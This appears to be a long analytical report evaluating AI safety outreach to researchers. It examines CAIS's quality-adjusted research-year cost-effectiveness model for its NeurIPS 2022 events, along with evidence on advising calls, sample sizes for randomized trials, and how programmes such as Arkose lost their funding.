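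The fellowship ran only once, and by December 2025 CAIS listed it among its past projects. In 2026, CAIS tried the format again for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations. The AI and Society Fellowship ran in San Francisco from June 1 to August 21 and paid a $25,000 stipend. Applicants didn't need to have done research on AI, but CAIS preferred people who had already thought about how it affects their discipline. CAIS expected only early results by the end, such as a draft article or a blog post, and hasn't published how many the fellows produced.

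The speakers announced for 2026 included law professors from Alabama, Minnesota and Utah, the same universities as three of the 2024 legal agenda's authors. If they are the same people, some who attended the 2023 law workshop were introducing other academics to the subject three years later. Most of the projects that CAIS now promotes, however, are for a wider public. The Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* features two introductory courses that anyone can take, one of them on Coursera.

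## A model of what outreach to professionals is worth

Arkose counted calls, FAR.AI counts guests and CAIS counts papers, so their own figures can't show which of them added the most research per dollar. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (July 2023) presents a model, built for CAIS, that estimates how much useful research was added by its social, workshop and prize competition at NeurIPS 2022. It compares each with paying a talented scientist to do safety research for a year. By its estimate, the social, which cost $5,200, was about 170 times as cost-effective.

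CAIS ran the events, and its staff supplied many of the assumptions. Hendrycks gave the modelers high-level guidance.

### The unit and the formula

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, in the present. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less than this, according to seven factors:

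| Factor | Meaning | Values in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher type | How many hours of a scientist's work CAIS would trade for an hour of this person's | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Ability compared with the average in machine learning | 1 for everyone at the three events |
| Labor | Research time, as a share of a full working year | Up to 1 |
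| Relevance | Value of an hour on this topic compared with an hour on adversarial robustness | 0 to 100 |
| Productivity | Output compared with the person's own peak | Changes with age |
| Time discount | Value of later research compared with research now | Falls by 20% a year |
| Chance of staying in AI | Probability that the person still works in the field | Falls over time |

Researcher type and ability stay the same throughout a career, apart from students who graduate, so they come outside the integral:

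**QARYs per participant = type × ability × ∫ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60 years**

The model multiplies the five changing factors together at each moment of the next 60 years and adds up the results, once for a world with the event and once for a world without it. The event's benefit is the difference between the two totals, summed over all the participants. Its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

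The modelers illustrate this with an imaginary program that spends $100,000 on 100 average scientists. Without the program, all of them would spend their careers on topics irrelevant to safety. The program gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. If the modelers ignore aging, discounting and people leaving the field, each scientist adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the program adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

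In the model, a 1% chance that a researcher switches to a new topic counts the same as a certainty that they spend 1% of their time on it. These are very different in practice, because one person who works on robustness for a whole career could found a research group, whereas 100 people who each spend 20 hours a year on it may never finish a paper.

The total in this example also depends heavily on the discount. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the 60 QARYs from 60 years of steady work shrink to about 4.5, the equivalent of 4.5 years of work done now.

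### Three events at NeurIPS 2022

The social was an evening event, and $2,400 of its $5,200 budget went on the event itself. The modelers put attendance at roughly 300, counting everyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

The workshop cost $110,000, of which $100,000 was prize money for papers. CAIS gave awards to researchers who added an appendix analyzing how their work related to existential risk. About 570 people took part, counting anyone who watched at least one full presentation.

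In the Trojan Detection Challenge, teams competed for $50,000 in prizes. A trojan is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave in response to a particular trigger. The challenge cost $65,000 in total and drew around 200 people, many of them engineers.

| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
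| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a scientist to study trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a PhD student to study trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The last two rows are baselines. In the model, one year of a scientist's work is worth 84 research years because the modelers assume that the scientist is ten times as able as average and that trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. These multiply to 100, and small deductions for discounting and productivity bring the total down to 84. The PhD student has the same two advantages, but a student's hour counts for a tenth of a scientist's, students are well below their peak, and some of the work comes years later.

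The challenge was the only one of the three events that required people to do highly relevant research, and it has the worst result. The modelers think that 2% of participants' research moved toward trojans afterwards, except among the engineers, who didn't change topics. Almost all of the difference between the events' results therefore comes from who attended and what the modelers think attendees did in later years.

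### Where the 150 QARYs come from

The modelers build up their estimates in four steps, which makes it possible to see what each assumption does.

| Step | Social | Workshop | Trojan Detection Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone counts as one scientist and moves 1% of their research to adversarial robustness for 60 years | 180 | 340 | 120 |
| Weight people by job | 400 | 710 | 45 |
| Use the modelers' estimates of how far topics shift | 2,100 | 5,200 | 360 |
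| Allow for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount | 150 | 360 | 26 |

Weighting people by job more than doubles the social's benefit because many professors attended, and cuts the challenge's benefit by more than half because many engineers entered. With these weights, the 300 or so people at the social count as about 670 scientists. If everyone except the professors averaged 0.7 of a scientist, there were about 50 professors, and they made up roughly 70% of that total. Counting each professor as one scientist would cut the social's benefit from 150 QARYs to about 50. It would also lower the value of PhD students, whom the modelers rate at 0.67 of a scientist after graduation partly because some become professors.

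The modelers describe the shift in research topics as very slight, and for the social it is about 0.05 on the relevance scale. If the new topic is as relevant as trojans, this could mean that each person moved 0.5% of their research to it, or about ten hours a year. It could equally mean that one or two of the 300 people switched completely for the rest of their careers.

The last step divides each result by about 14, almost entirely because of the discount. The estimate for the social then reduces to 670 scientists × 0.05 × 4.5 years ≈ 150 QARYs.

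The modelers justify the 20% by pointing out that new research topics often grow exponentially at first, so early work has more influence on a field's direction. They guess that if mechanistic interpretability had started a year sooner, it would have had 20% more researchers. They find even 30% plausible, which would reduce the value of a long career from 4.5 present years to 2.8, while 10% would raise it to up to 9.5. They acknowledge the opposing view that the most useful safety research can't be done until there are more advanced models and better concepts. On that view, later research could be worth more than today's, and a social that changes careers slowly would lose no value because of the delay. The choice of percentage hardly affects how the three events compare, since all aim to change research immediately.

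Because of the discount, the estimate is now largely testable. If each year's delay reduces a benefit's value by 20%, about 60% of the social's benefit should have arrived in the four years since it took place. The modelers recommended comparing participants' publications before and after an event with those of similar people who didn't attend. Their own method was to ask practitioners what they believed and adjust the answers for consistency, which they called "not a robust method" for such an important number.

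### Cheapness

The social does so well mainly because it cost about $15 per person, compared with $200 for the workshop, $300 for the challenge and $500,000 for the scientist. It needed to add only about 0.9 QARYs to match the scientist's value per dollar, which one average scientist could do by spending about an extra month on trojans.

That is a low threshold for an event with 300 guests, so the finding that a cheap social can be more cost-effective than a salary is more believable than the figure of 170 times. The finding also holds under a different baseline. The modelers assume that the scientist stops researching trojans when the grant ends, but even if the scientist continued for life, the grant would add at most about 450 QARYs, or 900 per million dollars.

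However, nobody could spend a million dollars on socials, because at $5,200 each it would pay for about 190 socials and 60,000 guests, more than twice the number of people who registered for NeurIPS in 2025. The modelers expect socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes, and they didn't conclude that CAIS should give up the other two.

They also tried two changes to the more expensive events. Cutting $75,000 of prize money from the workshop reduces its benefit from 360 QARYs to 250 but doubles its cost-effectiveness, to 7,000 QARYs per million dollars. The prize money therefore buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, which is still well above either baseline.

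The other change replaces the Trojan Detection Challenge with a prize competition for research on stopping AI systems from seeking power, at a total cost of $50,000. This raises the benefit from 26 QARYs to 490. The modelers gave power-seeking a relevance of 100, compared with 10 for trojans. Apart from cutting the prize money by $15,000, they changed little else.

FAR.AI's New Orleans workshop cost at least $1,117 per guest, about 75 times as much as the social. By this measure, each guest would have needed to add 0.19 QARYs for the workshop to match the scientist. In CAIS's model, the average guest at the social adds about 0.5 QARYs, so anyone who accepts that figure should expect a two-day workshop to exceed 0.19 per guest easily.

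### Disagreement by a factor of a thousand

The prize on power-seeking shows how sensitive the results are to relevance. Two people could agree about everything that happened after the social, including that guests moved 1% of their research from topics with no relevance to safety to one new topic, but disagree about how much that topic matters. One might think it matters as much as adversarial robustness, and the other might think it matters a thousand times as much.

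The first person would credit the social with 670 × 0.01 × 4.5 ≈ 30 QARYs, and the second with about 30,000. Someone who expects ordinary engineering to fix robustness, and who believes that power-seeking AI could kill everyone, might well value an hour of work on power-seeking a thousand times as much as an hour on robustness. If the two people also disagreed about how many guests changed topics, the gap would be wider. The modelers also conclude that two plausible views of relevance can give final results that differ by more than three orders of magnitude.

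A survey of publications could show whether guests moved 1% of their research to a new topic or none of it, but not how much that topic matters for preventing a catastrophe. A funder who uses QARYs has to answer that question first, and most of the difference between a good program and a bad one may come from the answer.

Relevance also never falls below zero in the model, so no event can count as harmful. The model omits the professor who leaves the social more hostile to safety research than before, and safety research that speeds up dangerous capabilities. This omission is serious for outreach, where the main worry is putting senior people off.

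### The value of one advising call

CAIS didn't apply its model to Arkose's calls, but the formula works for them too. Suppose a professor whose research is unrelated to safety starts work on adversarial robustness now rather than in six weeks because of a call. Most of those who gave Arkose feedback expected to gain up to three months, and six weeks is the midpoint of that range.

| Input | Professor counted as ten scientists | Professor counted as one scientist |
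| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher type | 10 | 1 |
| Ability (average) | 1 | 1 |
| Extra full-time research on safety (6 of 50 working weeks) | 0.12 years | 0.12 years |
| Gain in relevance (from 0 to 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Productivity (at peak) | 1 | 1 |
| Time discount (the work happens now) | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of staying in AI for six weeks | 1 | 1 |
| **Result** | **1.2 QARYs** | **0.12 QARYs** |

The modelers don't explain why a professor counts as ten scientists. Supervision, the obvious reason, accounts for only part of that weight. By their own weights, a group of six PhD students counts as only 0.6 of a scientist, or about 4 once all of them have graduated. The rest would have to come from the professor's own talent and standing. The model also does some double counting if a professor brings students to the same event, because the students count both as part of the professor's influence and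 in their own right.

A weight of one may be more accurate for a gain of six weeks. Students in the middle of a project can't change topics after their supervisor has a call, and a professor's reputation won't change much in that time. The weight of ten makes more sense for a permanent change of direction, because new students have time to join and papers have time to influence others.

How the calls compare with CAIS's baselines depends on this one weight. Arkose probably spent $3,700 to $5,400 for each person who reported any acceleration. If all of them had been professors like this one, the calls would have added 220 to 320 QARYs per million dollars at a weight of ten, more than the 170 from paying the scientist. At a weight of one, they would have added 22 to 32, less than the 35 from paying the PhD student.

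Other inputs matter as much. If the professor took up trojans instead, with a relevance of 10, every figure for the call would be ten times as high. A professor who gave safety only a quarter of their research time would add a quarter as much. If the professor would have started in two years anyway, the extra six weeks would fall about two years from now, and the discount would reduce 1.2 QARYs to about 0.8. The imaginary professor from the account of Arkose's calls, who studies misleading images, already works on adversarial robustness, so the call would add value only if it led them to a more relevant topic.

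The same arithmetic casts doubt on the estimate for the social. A professor who stayed there for six minutes adds, on average, 10 × 0.05 × 4.5 ≈ 2.2 QARYs, nearly twice as much as a professor whom a call brings into robustness research six weeks early. It is hard to believe that a party does more than a successful conversation about the professor's own work. Either people at the social changed their research less than the modelers thought, or the people Arkose spoke to gained much more than six weeks. (A few did expect to.)

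### Does an earlier start add any research?

The calculation so far assumes that the professor stops working on safety on the same date either way, for instance at retirement, so starting earlier adds six weeks of safety research.

If a professor has funding for a three-year project, starting six weeks sooner means finishing six weeks sooner. The total amount of research stays the same, and the only benefit is that the results arrive earlier. With the 20% discount and a weight of ten, that is worth about 0.6 QARYs, half the original figure. The benefit is zero for someone who doesn't think earlier research is more valuable.

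The end date may also depend on AI rather than on the professor. If very capable systems arrive in a particular year and safety research after that comes too late, every week gained beforehand matters, even if the professor would have continued for another decade. People who expect such systems soon therefore have more reason to value a gain of a few weeks or months.

The answers on Arkose's feedback form don't show when people would have stopped doing research, so nobody can tell how many of the reported months were extra research and how many were the same research done earlier.

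### Disclaimers and criticism

The modelers called their assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone", and said most came second-hand after "a short moment of thought". They then adjusted the numbers for consistency and to reconcile the views of CAIS staff with those of outside practitioners. They intended the model to inform decisions rather than determine them, and warned that it leaves out interactions between programs, threshold effects and diffuse effects.

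The interactions may matter for outreach. A professor might ignore an email, meet someone at a social a year later, and apply for a grant the year after that. In the model, the social would count for whatever average shift the modelers had chosen, even if the email or the grant had caused the change.

They also tested changes to less controversial inputs, such as wages or the share of senior people. The results for the workshop and the challenge were fairly stable. The results for the social were less stable because its budget was so small that only about $2,600 was left after fixed costs. If labor had cost more than expected, there might have been no money for guests.

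The most detailed public criticism came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who went through the code behind *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. In the code, the social raised the average relevance of guests' research from 0.206 to 0.2574, an increase of about 0.05, or 25%. Both this increase and the resulting half a QARY per guest seemed surprising to the reader for one evening. The reader wondered whether the modelers knew of an especially valuable collaboration that began there.

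The reader also noticed that the code seemed to divide by 400 guests in one place but produce an average of about 312 elsewhere. If this is a mistake, correcting it would change the result by less than a third. The 25% shift matters much more, because the benefit is proportional to it and the modelers published no evidence for its size.

Even so, the criticism shows the advantage of a public model. Anyone can find the 0.05, disagree with it and work out how a different value would change the result, which isn't possible when a funder rejects an application without giving reasons. The modelers asked people with other views to publish their own models.

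### Later estimates

Few people have accepted that invitation for outreach to professionals. Sam Holton compared the QARY results with an estimate for AI Safety Camp, which puts people who are new to the field into research teams. Holton estimated that each new safety researcher costs about $30,000. At ten QARYs per researcher, that would give 333 per million dollars, but another reader objected that with a 20% discount no career can be worth ten QARYs, and that an engineer counts for only a tenth as much as a scientist. Holton revised the figure to about 75, and a three-year delay before people start work would halve that. The social's 29,000 is nearly 400 times as high as 75, although most of its guests went back to what they were doing before.

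A September 2025 analysis, *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, uses a similar unit for videos, the "quality-adjusted viewer-minute" per dollar. It starts with communications because metrics are easier to get for that work than for technical safety research. YouTube records how long people watch, so only the quality weights depend on judgment. The QARY model also relies on judgment to estimate the change in people's research.

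*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 post, estimates that one more early-career safety researcher does as much good each year as a few million dollars given to highly effective charities, though the result depends heavily on unknown inputs. One commenter replied that people shouldn't enter the field unless they can explain how safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it, and also doubted that a forecast of advanced AI cited in the post had ever existed. The estimate is of little use for choosing between calls and workshops, because if a researcher is worth millions of dollars a year, almost any program that recruits a few will look worth far more than it costs.

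Professional funders haven't found a better method. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that bringing an equally talented friend into the field for life can nearly double a person's impact. But Asya admits to having no "rigorous method" for comparing such work with direct research, and relies on intuition, case studies and surveys of what influenced people's careers. The argument is strongest for a friend who changes careers completely, but the guests at CAIS's social were mostly strangers, and the modelers' estimate for them amounts to ten hours a year.

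## What the reported results can and cannot show

Arkose, FAR.AI and CAIS have published many figures about the people they reached, but no comparison with similar people they didn't reach. Readers can use each kind of figure to answer a narrow question, but not to work out how much safety research the program added.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Why it can't show how much research the program added |
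| --- | --- | --- |
| Attendance (FAR.AI, CAIS) | How many people came? | Many guests may already work on safety |
| Testimonials (Arkose, FAR.AI) | How did the program help the people it helped most? | The organization chooses whom to quote |
| Self-reported acceleration (Arkose) | Did people leave a call expecting to act sooner? | They may not have acted, and about half didn't answer |
| Papers (CAIS) | Did people use the resources for research? | They might have written the papers anyway |
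| Modelled research years (CAIS) | What is an event worth if the assumptions are right? | The change in people's research is one of the assumptions |

The last row is based on the least observation, although it looks the most like an answer because it is in units of research. By contrast, the count of over 300 attendees in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* is probably accurate, but it gives a funder almost no information about what they did next. Testimonials can also be credible but irrelevant. On FAR.AI's *Alignment Workshop* page, Yoshua Bengio praises its conferences and community for supporting coordinated global action on AI safety research. He is well placed to judge that, but coordinating safety researchers is different from recruiting new ones.

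Other AI safety programs have the same gap. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 of them, mostly fellowships and courses. None had published results for a comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Arkose published its response rate, so it was unusually open by this standard.

### Who takes part, and who answers

Only 2.3% of the people Arkose emailed responded. People who agree to a call are probably more curious about AI safety than those who ignore the email, and that curiosity might have led them to safety research without the call. Thomas-Walters noticed a similar problem at MATS, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, since people that keen would often have found another way into the field.

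Surveys add a second layer of selection because only some participants reply. Bakwa Kanyinga, Gogovor and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of continuing professional development courses on physician behavioral intention*, followed 329 people who attended medical courses in Quebec. Six months later, 47 replied. Of the 38 who had also filled in a form right after their course, 31 (82%) said they had adopted the practice the course recommended, but those 31 were only 9% of everyone who attended. Arkose's six-month form has the same weakness, since few people returned it.

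People may also give kind answers to an adviser who has just spent half an hour helping them. It is hard to say how much this raised Arkose's figures, but research on other behavior suggests that people describe their own actions too favorably. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites a review in which people's intentions and sense of control explained 31% of the variation in what they said they did, but only 20% when researchers measured the behavior objectively. Having someone outside the organization collect the answers would reduce the pressure to be polite, but people would still tend to remember their actions as consistent with their intentions.

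### From intention to action

Intentions predict behavior, but loosely. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between what people intended and what they did. That correlation probably overstates what a call can achieve, because it includes intentions people had formed on their own. Conner and Norman report that in experiments designed to change intentions, a medium-to-large change in intention typically produces only a small-to-medium change in behavior.

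Intentions predict behavior less well when they are unstable and, at least in some studies, when the task is hard. Across seven studies of physical activity, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 for people whose intentions stayed the same over time and 0.27 for people whose intentions changed. Both conditions apply to newcomers, such as a professor who first heard the arguments half an hour ago, because their intentions are new and the task is difficult.

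Scientists also don't always do what they say they will. *Data sharing statements* describes emails to 419 researchers who had stated in clinical papers that they would share their data on request. Only 137 replied, and 43, about 10% of those emailed, were able or willing to share. Another 49 agreed on certain conditions. Some had legal reasons to refuse, and some may have made the promise only to satisfy a journal. Still, sending a file is much less work than starting a new line of research.

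People seem more likely to follow through on specific commitments. Chahal, Northrip and Silva (2019), in *Are You Ready for Change?*, cite studies in which 50% to 67% of health professionals who committed to a change after training later made one. If the 114 people who set goals with Arkose did as well, 57 to 76 of them followed through, or 18% to 24% of everyone it called. That would be a good result, although some goals may have been as small as reading a paper. Arkose checked on people's progress, so it could have published the number of goals they met, which would be among the most useful figures to have.

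### Interest that was growing anyway

Even a reliable record of what people did after a call wouldn't show that the call caused it. Arkose held its calls while AI was constantly in the news and many students were moving into safety research. A professor who started a safety project in 2025 may have had an Arkose call, three students asking about the subject and a new grant program to apply to.

Suppose 5% of the people Arkose called had published on safety before their call, and 15% had two years later. If similar researchers who got no call went from 5% to 12% over the same period, the calls would account for only about three of the ten percentage points. A before-and-after count with no comparison group would put the effect of the calls at all ten.

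### Trials with doctors and scientists

Medical researchers have tested a method much like an advising call. In "academic detailing", a trained visitor, often a pharmacist or doctor, discusses the evidence about a treatment with individual doctors or small groups, adapting the conversation to what they already know and do. Health services borrowed the method from drug companies' sales representatives. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies. In the 36 with the lowest risk of bias, the median change was 4 percentage points in the intended direction. Results varied widely. High-risk prescribing fell by 1.5 points in a Scottish trial, while adherence to guidelines on childhood diarrhea rose by 48.5 points in Nepal after four sessions of under half an hour each.

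Researchers can measure such effects without asking anyone how they feel about the visit, as a large Belgian trial did. In *The implementation of academic detailing and its effectiveness on appropriate prescribing*, Bruyndonckx, Verhoeven and colleagues (2018) randomly chose which of 3,529 general practices to invite to a 15- to 20-minute visit about painkillers. They took the outcomes from insurance records, and the doctors learned of the study only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. The main analysis compared all invited practices with the uninvited ones, whether or not a visit took place. Otherwise the trial would have compared cooperative practices with all the others. Only one of the four main outcomes clearly improved. The odds that a patient on anti-inflammatory painkillers got a recommended one rose by 19%.

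These trials make it plausible that a short conversation can change what a busy professional does. They also give reason to keep expectations modest, since prescribing a different painkiller is easy for a doctor, and most of the 36 better studies combined the visits with other measures, such as feedback on the doctor's own prescribing. They help little with choosing between calls and workshops, because O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues (2007), in *Educational outreach visits*, found only three trials that compared individual visits with group ones, with mixed results.

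The best evidence on workshops comes from *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, for which Boudreau, Brady and colleagues persuaded Harvard's medical school to redesign a grant competition as an experiment. Anyone who wanted to apply for a share of $800,000 had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organizers randomly divided the 402 participants among 12 rooms. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information about each other as people in the same room, but hadn't had the 90 minutes face to face.

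Sharing a room raised the chance that two people would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%. With only about 6,500 same-room pairs, this 75% increase amounts to roughly eight extra pairs. The confidence interval ranged from almost no effect to more than double the original rate. The effect was stronger for pairs who worked in the same clinical area, which suggests that workshops may do more to match people within a specialty than to draw in outsiders.

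Conditions at Harvard were favorable, with money on offer and colleagues close by, but the trial is still good reason to think that meetings can create collaborations that a list of names wouldn't. FAR.AI could run a similar test by randomly assigning guests to discussion groups and later checking which pairs had written papers together, though it would have to combine several workshops to get enough pairs. The test would show whether the workshops create collaborations, but not whether they bring anyone into AI safety, because everyone in the test would have attended.

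### A randomized trial of advising calls

The charity Animal Advocacy Careers has run a trial of calls much like Arkose's. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports on these one-hour calls, which were for people who wanted to help animals through their work. The charity randomly chose 68 of 134 applicants to invite, and 62 of them had a call. It apologized to the other 66 that it couldn't offer them one.

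Six months later, people who had received an invitation scored better than the control group on some measures of career progress, but their attitudes had hardly changed. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reanalyzed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. More people in the control group than in the invited group did not answer the second survey. If the people who stop answering differ between the groups, the groups are no longer comparable, and randomizing loses some of its benefit.

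Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, so that it didn't have to rely only on people answering a form. It considered the results promising, but it had checked after only 7.5 to 13 months, probably too soon for most people to have changed jobs. The trial shows that a small organization can randomize calls, but 134 people are too few to learn much from.

### How many people a trial would need

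Suppose that 10% of researchers would do some safety work within a year without a call, and 20% would do so after one. With 200 people in each group, that is about 20 and 40 people. Chance typically shifts the difference between two groups of this size by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so a true difference of 10 points would be about 2.8 times that typical shift.

That ratio of 2.8 is the usual target. It is the sum of 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is:

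**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the share of people who do safety work without a call, and p₂ is the share who do it after a call. If these are 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196 people per group, or about 400 in total. Arkose called 311 people. If 9% of those offered a call never had it, as in the animal advocacy trial, each group would need about 230 people.

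Doubling the share of people who do safety work is also an optimistic assumption. Smaller effects require far larger trials, because the required sample size depends on the square of the difference between groups. If calls raised the share by 4 percentage points, the median effect in the better studies of academic detailing, each group would need about 1,030 people.

The gain of one to three months that Arkose hoped for would be even harder to detect. If 10% of researchers who get no call start safety work over a year at a steady rate, calls that moved everyone's start forward by three months would raise that share to only 12.5%. Detecting that difference would take about 2,500 people in each group, so a trial on Arkose's scale might find no significant effect even if every call worked as Arkose hoped.

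Randomizing who gets an email would avoid turning away volunteers, but the trial would have to be very large. At a 2.3% response rate, even if every response led to a call, the calls would raise the share of the emailed group doing safety work from 10% to only 10.23%. To detect that difference, the formula gives about 270,000 people in each group. About 27,000 in each would do safety work anyway, and the trial would have to detect roughly 620 more among those who got the email. Sending the emails at 500 a week would take more than ten years.

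The groups could be smaller if safety work is rarer. If only 1% of researchers would do any without a call, and calls still added 10 percentage points among those who had one, each group would need about 33,000 people. That is still about the most emails Arkose could have sent in a year and a half, and an equal number of people would have to go uncontacted for comparison.

Randomized emails are better suited to testing the invitation itself. Sending about 1,650 copies of each of two versions would be enough to detect a rise in the response rate from 2.3% to 4%, and would take under seven weeks at Arkose's fastest pace. An organization could use this test to learn whether mentioning catastrophic risk makes people less likely to reply, but not whether it annoys those who would never have replied.

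### Why a waiting list is more practical

A better design would randomize people after they have agreed to a call. One group would get the call immediately and the other a year later, and the comparison would end just before the second group's calls. Nearly everyone in the first group would have a call, so the trial would need hundreds of people instead of hundreds of thousands. Everyone would also get the help they had asked for. This matters because Animal Advocacy Careers, after using a control group that received nothing, decided not to do so again.

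Some people would lose interest while waiting, and others might put off a decision until they had received the promised advice, which would make the calls look more effective than they are. A year is too short for many research projects to reach publication, so the trial would also have to count things like grant applications and workshop papers.

A waiting list is easiest to justify when more people want calls than an organization can handle, but Arkose had fewer. At about four new people a week, it would have needed nearly two years to recruit 400, then another year to follow the last of them. A trial would probably require several organizations to pool their participants, or a funder to pay for it from the start.

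People who expect very capable AI soon may see any delay as unacceptable. Commenting on the audit of talent programs, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to randomizing admissions because "every MATS cohort counts" when there may be only a few years left. He also pointed out that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose whom to work with. Only the objection about urgency applies to calls. One compromise would be to email the waiting group a reading list and funding links immediately. The trial would then test whether the conversation adds anything to the email, which is most of what a funder needs to know before paying for callers.

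### What organizations can measure without a trial

Thomas-Walters recommends comparing applicants who barely got into a program with those who just missed out. The two groups should be very similar because selection is imprecise. Thomas-Walters cites one set of ratings of 60 junior safety researchers in which the two who later did best had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". FAR.AI turns applicants away, so it could make this comparison if it keeps a record of how it ranked them.

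A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, objected that a course's three best participants may matter more than the other 12 combined, and that those three don't resemble anyone who narrowly missed out. Another commenter suggested that a few participants might account for most of a program's impact. Thomas-Walters replied to the second commenter that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is a good answer for students who have already decided to enter the field, but a weaker one for professors, because the best person on an invitation list may be an eminent professor who had no plan to work on safety.

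Arkose had no rejected applicants to use as a comparison group, but people took up its offer at different times. Someone who had a call in December 2023 could be compared with someone who booked one in June 2025, using the later person's publications from before their own call. Both were willing to talk and lived through the same news about AI. The comparison would be imperfect, since people may book a call just as they are getting interested, but it would be much fairer than comparing people who replied with people who didn't.

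Public records make this kind of tracking feasible. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that around 80% still worked in AI safety. He did not determine how many would have been working in the field without the fellowship. For professors, publications are more informative than job titles, because a professor can change topic without changing jobs. Whoever judges which papers count as safety research should not know who had a call, or familiar names and convenient labels will influence the count. Publications would still miss company researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

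### Privacy

Arkose's caution about privacy is reasonable for individual cases. Describing someone as a robotics professor in a small country who took up safety research in 2024 might identify them, and they may not want colleagues to know that an advocacy group influenced that decision. FAR.AI's off-the-record rule, described in *London Alignment Workshop*, similarly helps keep guests' conversations private.

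Neither concern prevents an organization from publishing totals. Arkose could have reported how many of the 179 people it reached by email had published on safety before their call, and how many had done so since, without naming anyone. An organization that wants outsiders to check the count can ask people for permission when they sign up. Thomas-Walters suggests a checkbox on the application form, and warns that reusing old applications requires fresh consent or a documented legal justification.

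Privacy is not always the obstacle to publishing results. After the audit appeared, a member of ML4Good's staff wrote that it had prompted them to publish an impact assessment they had previously used only to apply for funding. Arkose's last calls took place in June 2025, about eighteen months ago. Thomas-Walters recommends a follow-up period of that length, so enough time has passed to follow up on Arkose's participants.

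## Who pays, and whether to reach professors or students

Researchers don't pay for outreach. Arkose's calls were free, and FAR.AI mentions no fee for its workshops, so both organizations have depended on donors. A program can be popular with researchers and still run out of money, and the few foundations that fund AI safety work largely decide which programs survive.

### How the money ran out twice

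The FTX Future Fund paid for most of the planned work of Gates's first organization, the AI Safety Field Building Hub. The Hub also had support from Stanford, two anonymous donors and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Hub finished its existing projects with the money it had left and closed in February 2023.

Gates wrote in the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* that FTX's collapse had ended any hope of growth. But the Hub had also failed at two of its main aims, training newcomers and taking on projects that other people suggested, and Gates found hiring and evaluating people stressful. The Hub would probably have changed a great deal even if FTX had survived.

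Gates expected the "ease and continuity of funding" to weigh heavily in any decision to return to this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Arkose $683,000 in mid-2023. But in the 12 months before a later funding request, Arkose raised only $10,000, from the same fund, enough for about 12 days of its running costs.

On May 8, 2025, Arkose asked the public for the $200,000 it needed. It would accept donations only if they reached that total, since a smaller sum would have delayed the crisis by only a few weeks. On Manifund, one person expressed interest in pledging $8,000 if the total got close. Arkose later withdrew the request.

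Arkose said in its closing announcement that over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and to several minor ones. It closed rather than redesign its work to appeal to them, because it had little money left and little idea what they wanted.

### What funders have and haven't said

Arkose reported in its May appeal that several funders had called it close to meeting their bar, and in its closing announcement that it had received "little to no feedback". Both can be true, because a funder can tell an applicant that it narrowly missed without explaining why.

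Arkose guessed that funders feared putting senior people off, but added that there were probably several factors. No funder appears to have publicly given a reason either way.

Before it closed, Arkose listed ways its project might fail. One was that its approach might not meet funders' standards even if Arkose carried it out well. Another was that AI safety might not be short of researchers, since many of the jobs and grants Arkose recommended were already very competitive. Nobody has said that funders shared these worries.

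Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has explained its thinking more fully than any other funder. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and had 11 staff when Asya described its work in early 2026. Arkose's $200,000 would have been about 0.13% of that $150 million. Arkose didn't name the funders that turned it down, but Open Philanthropy was almost certainly among "all of the major funders".

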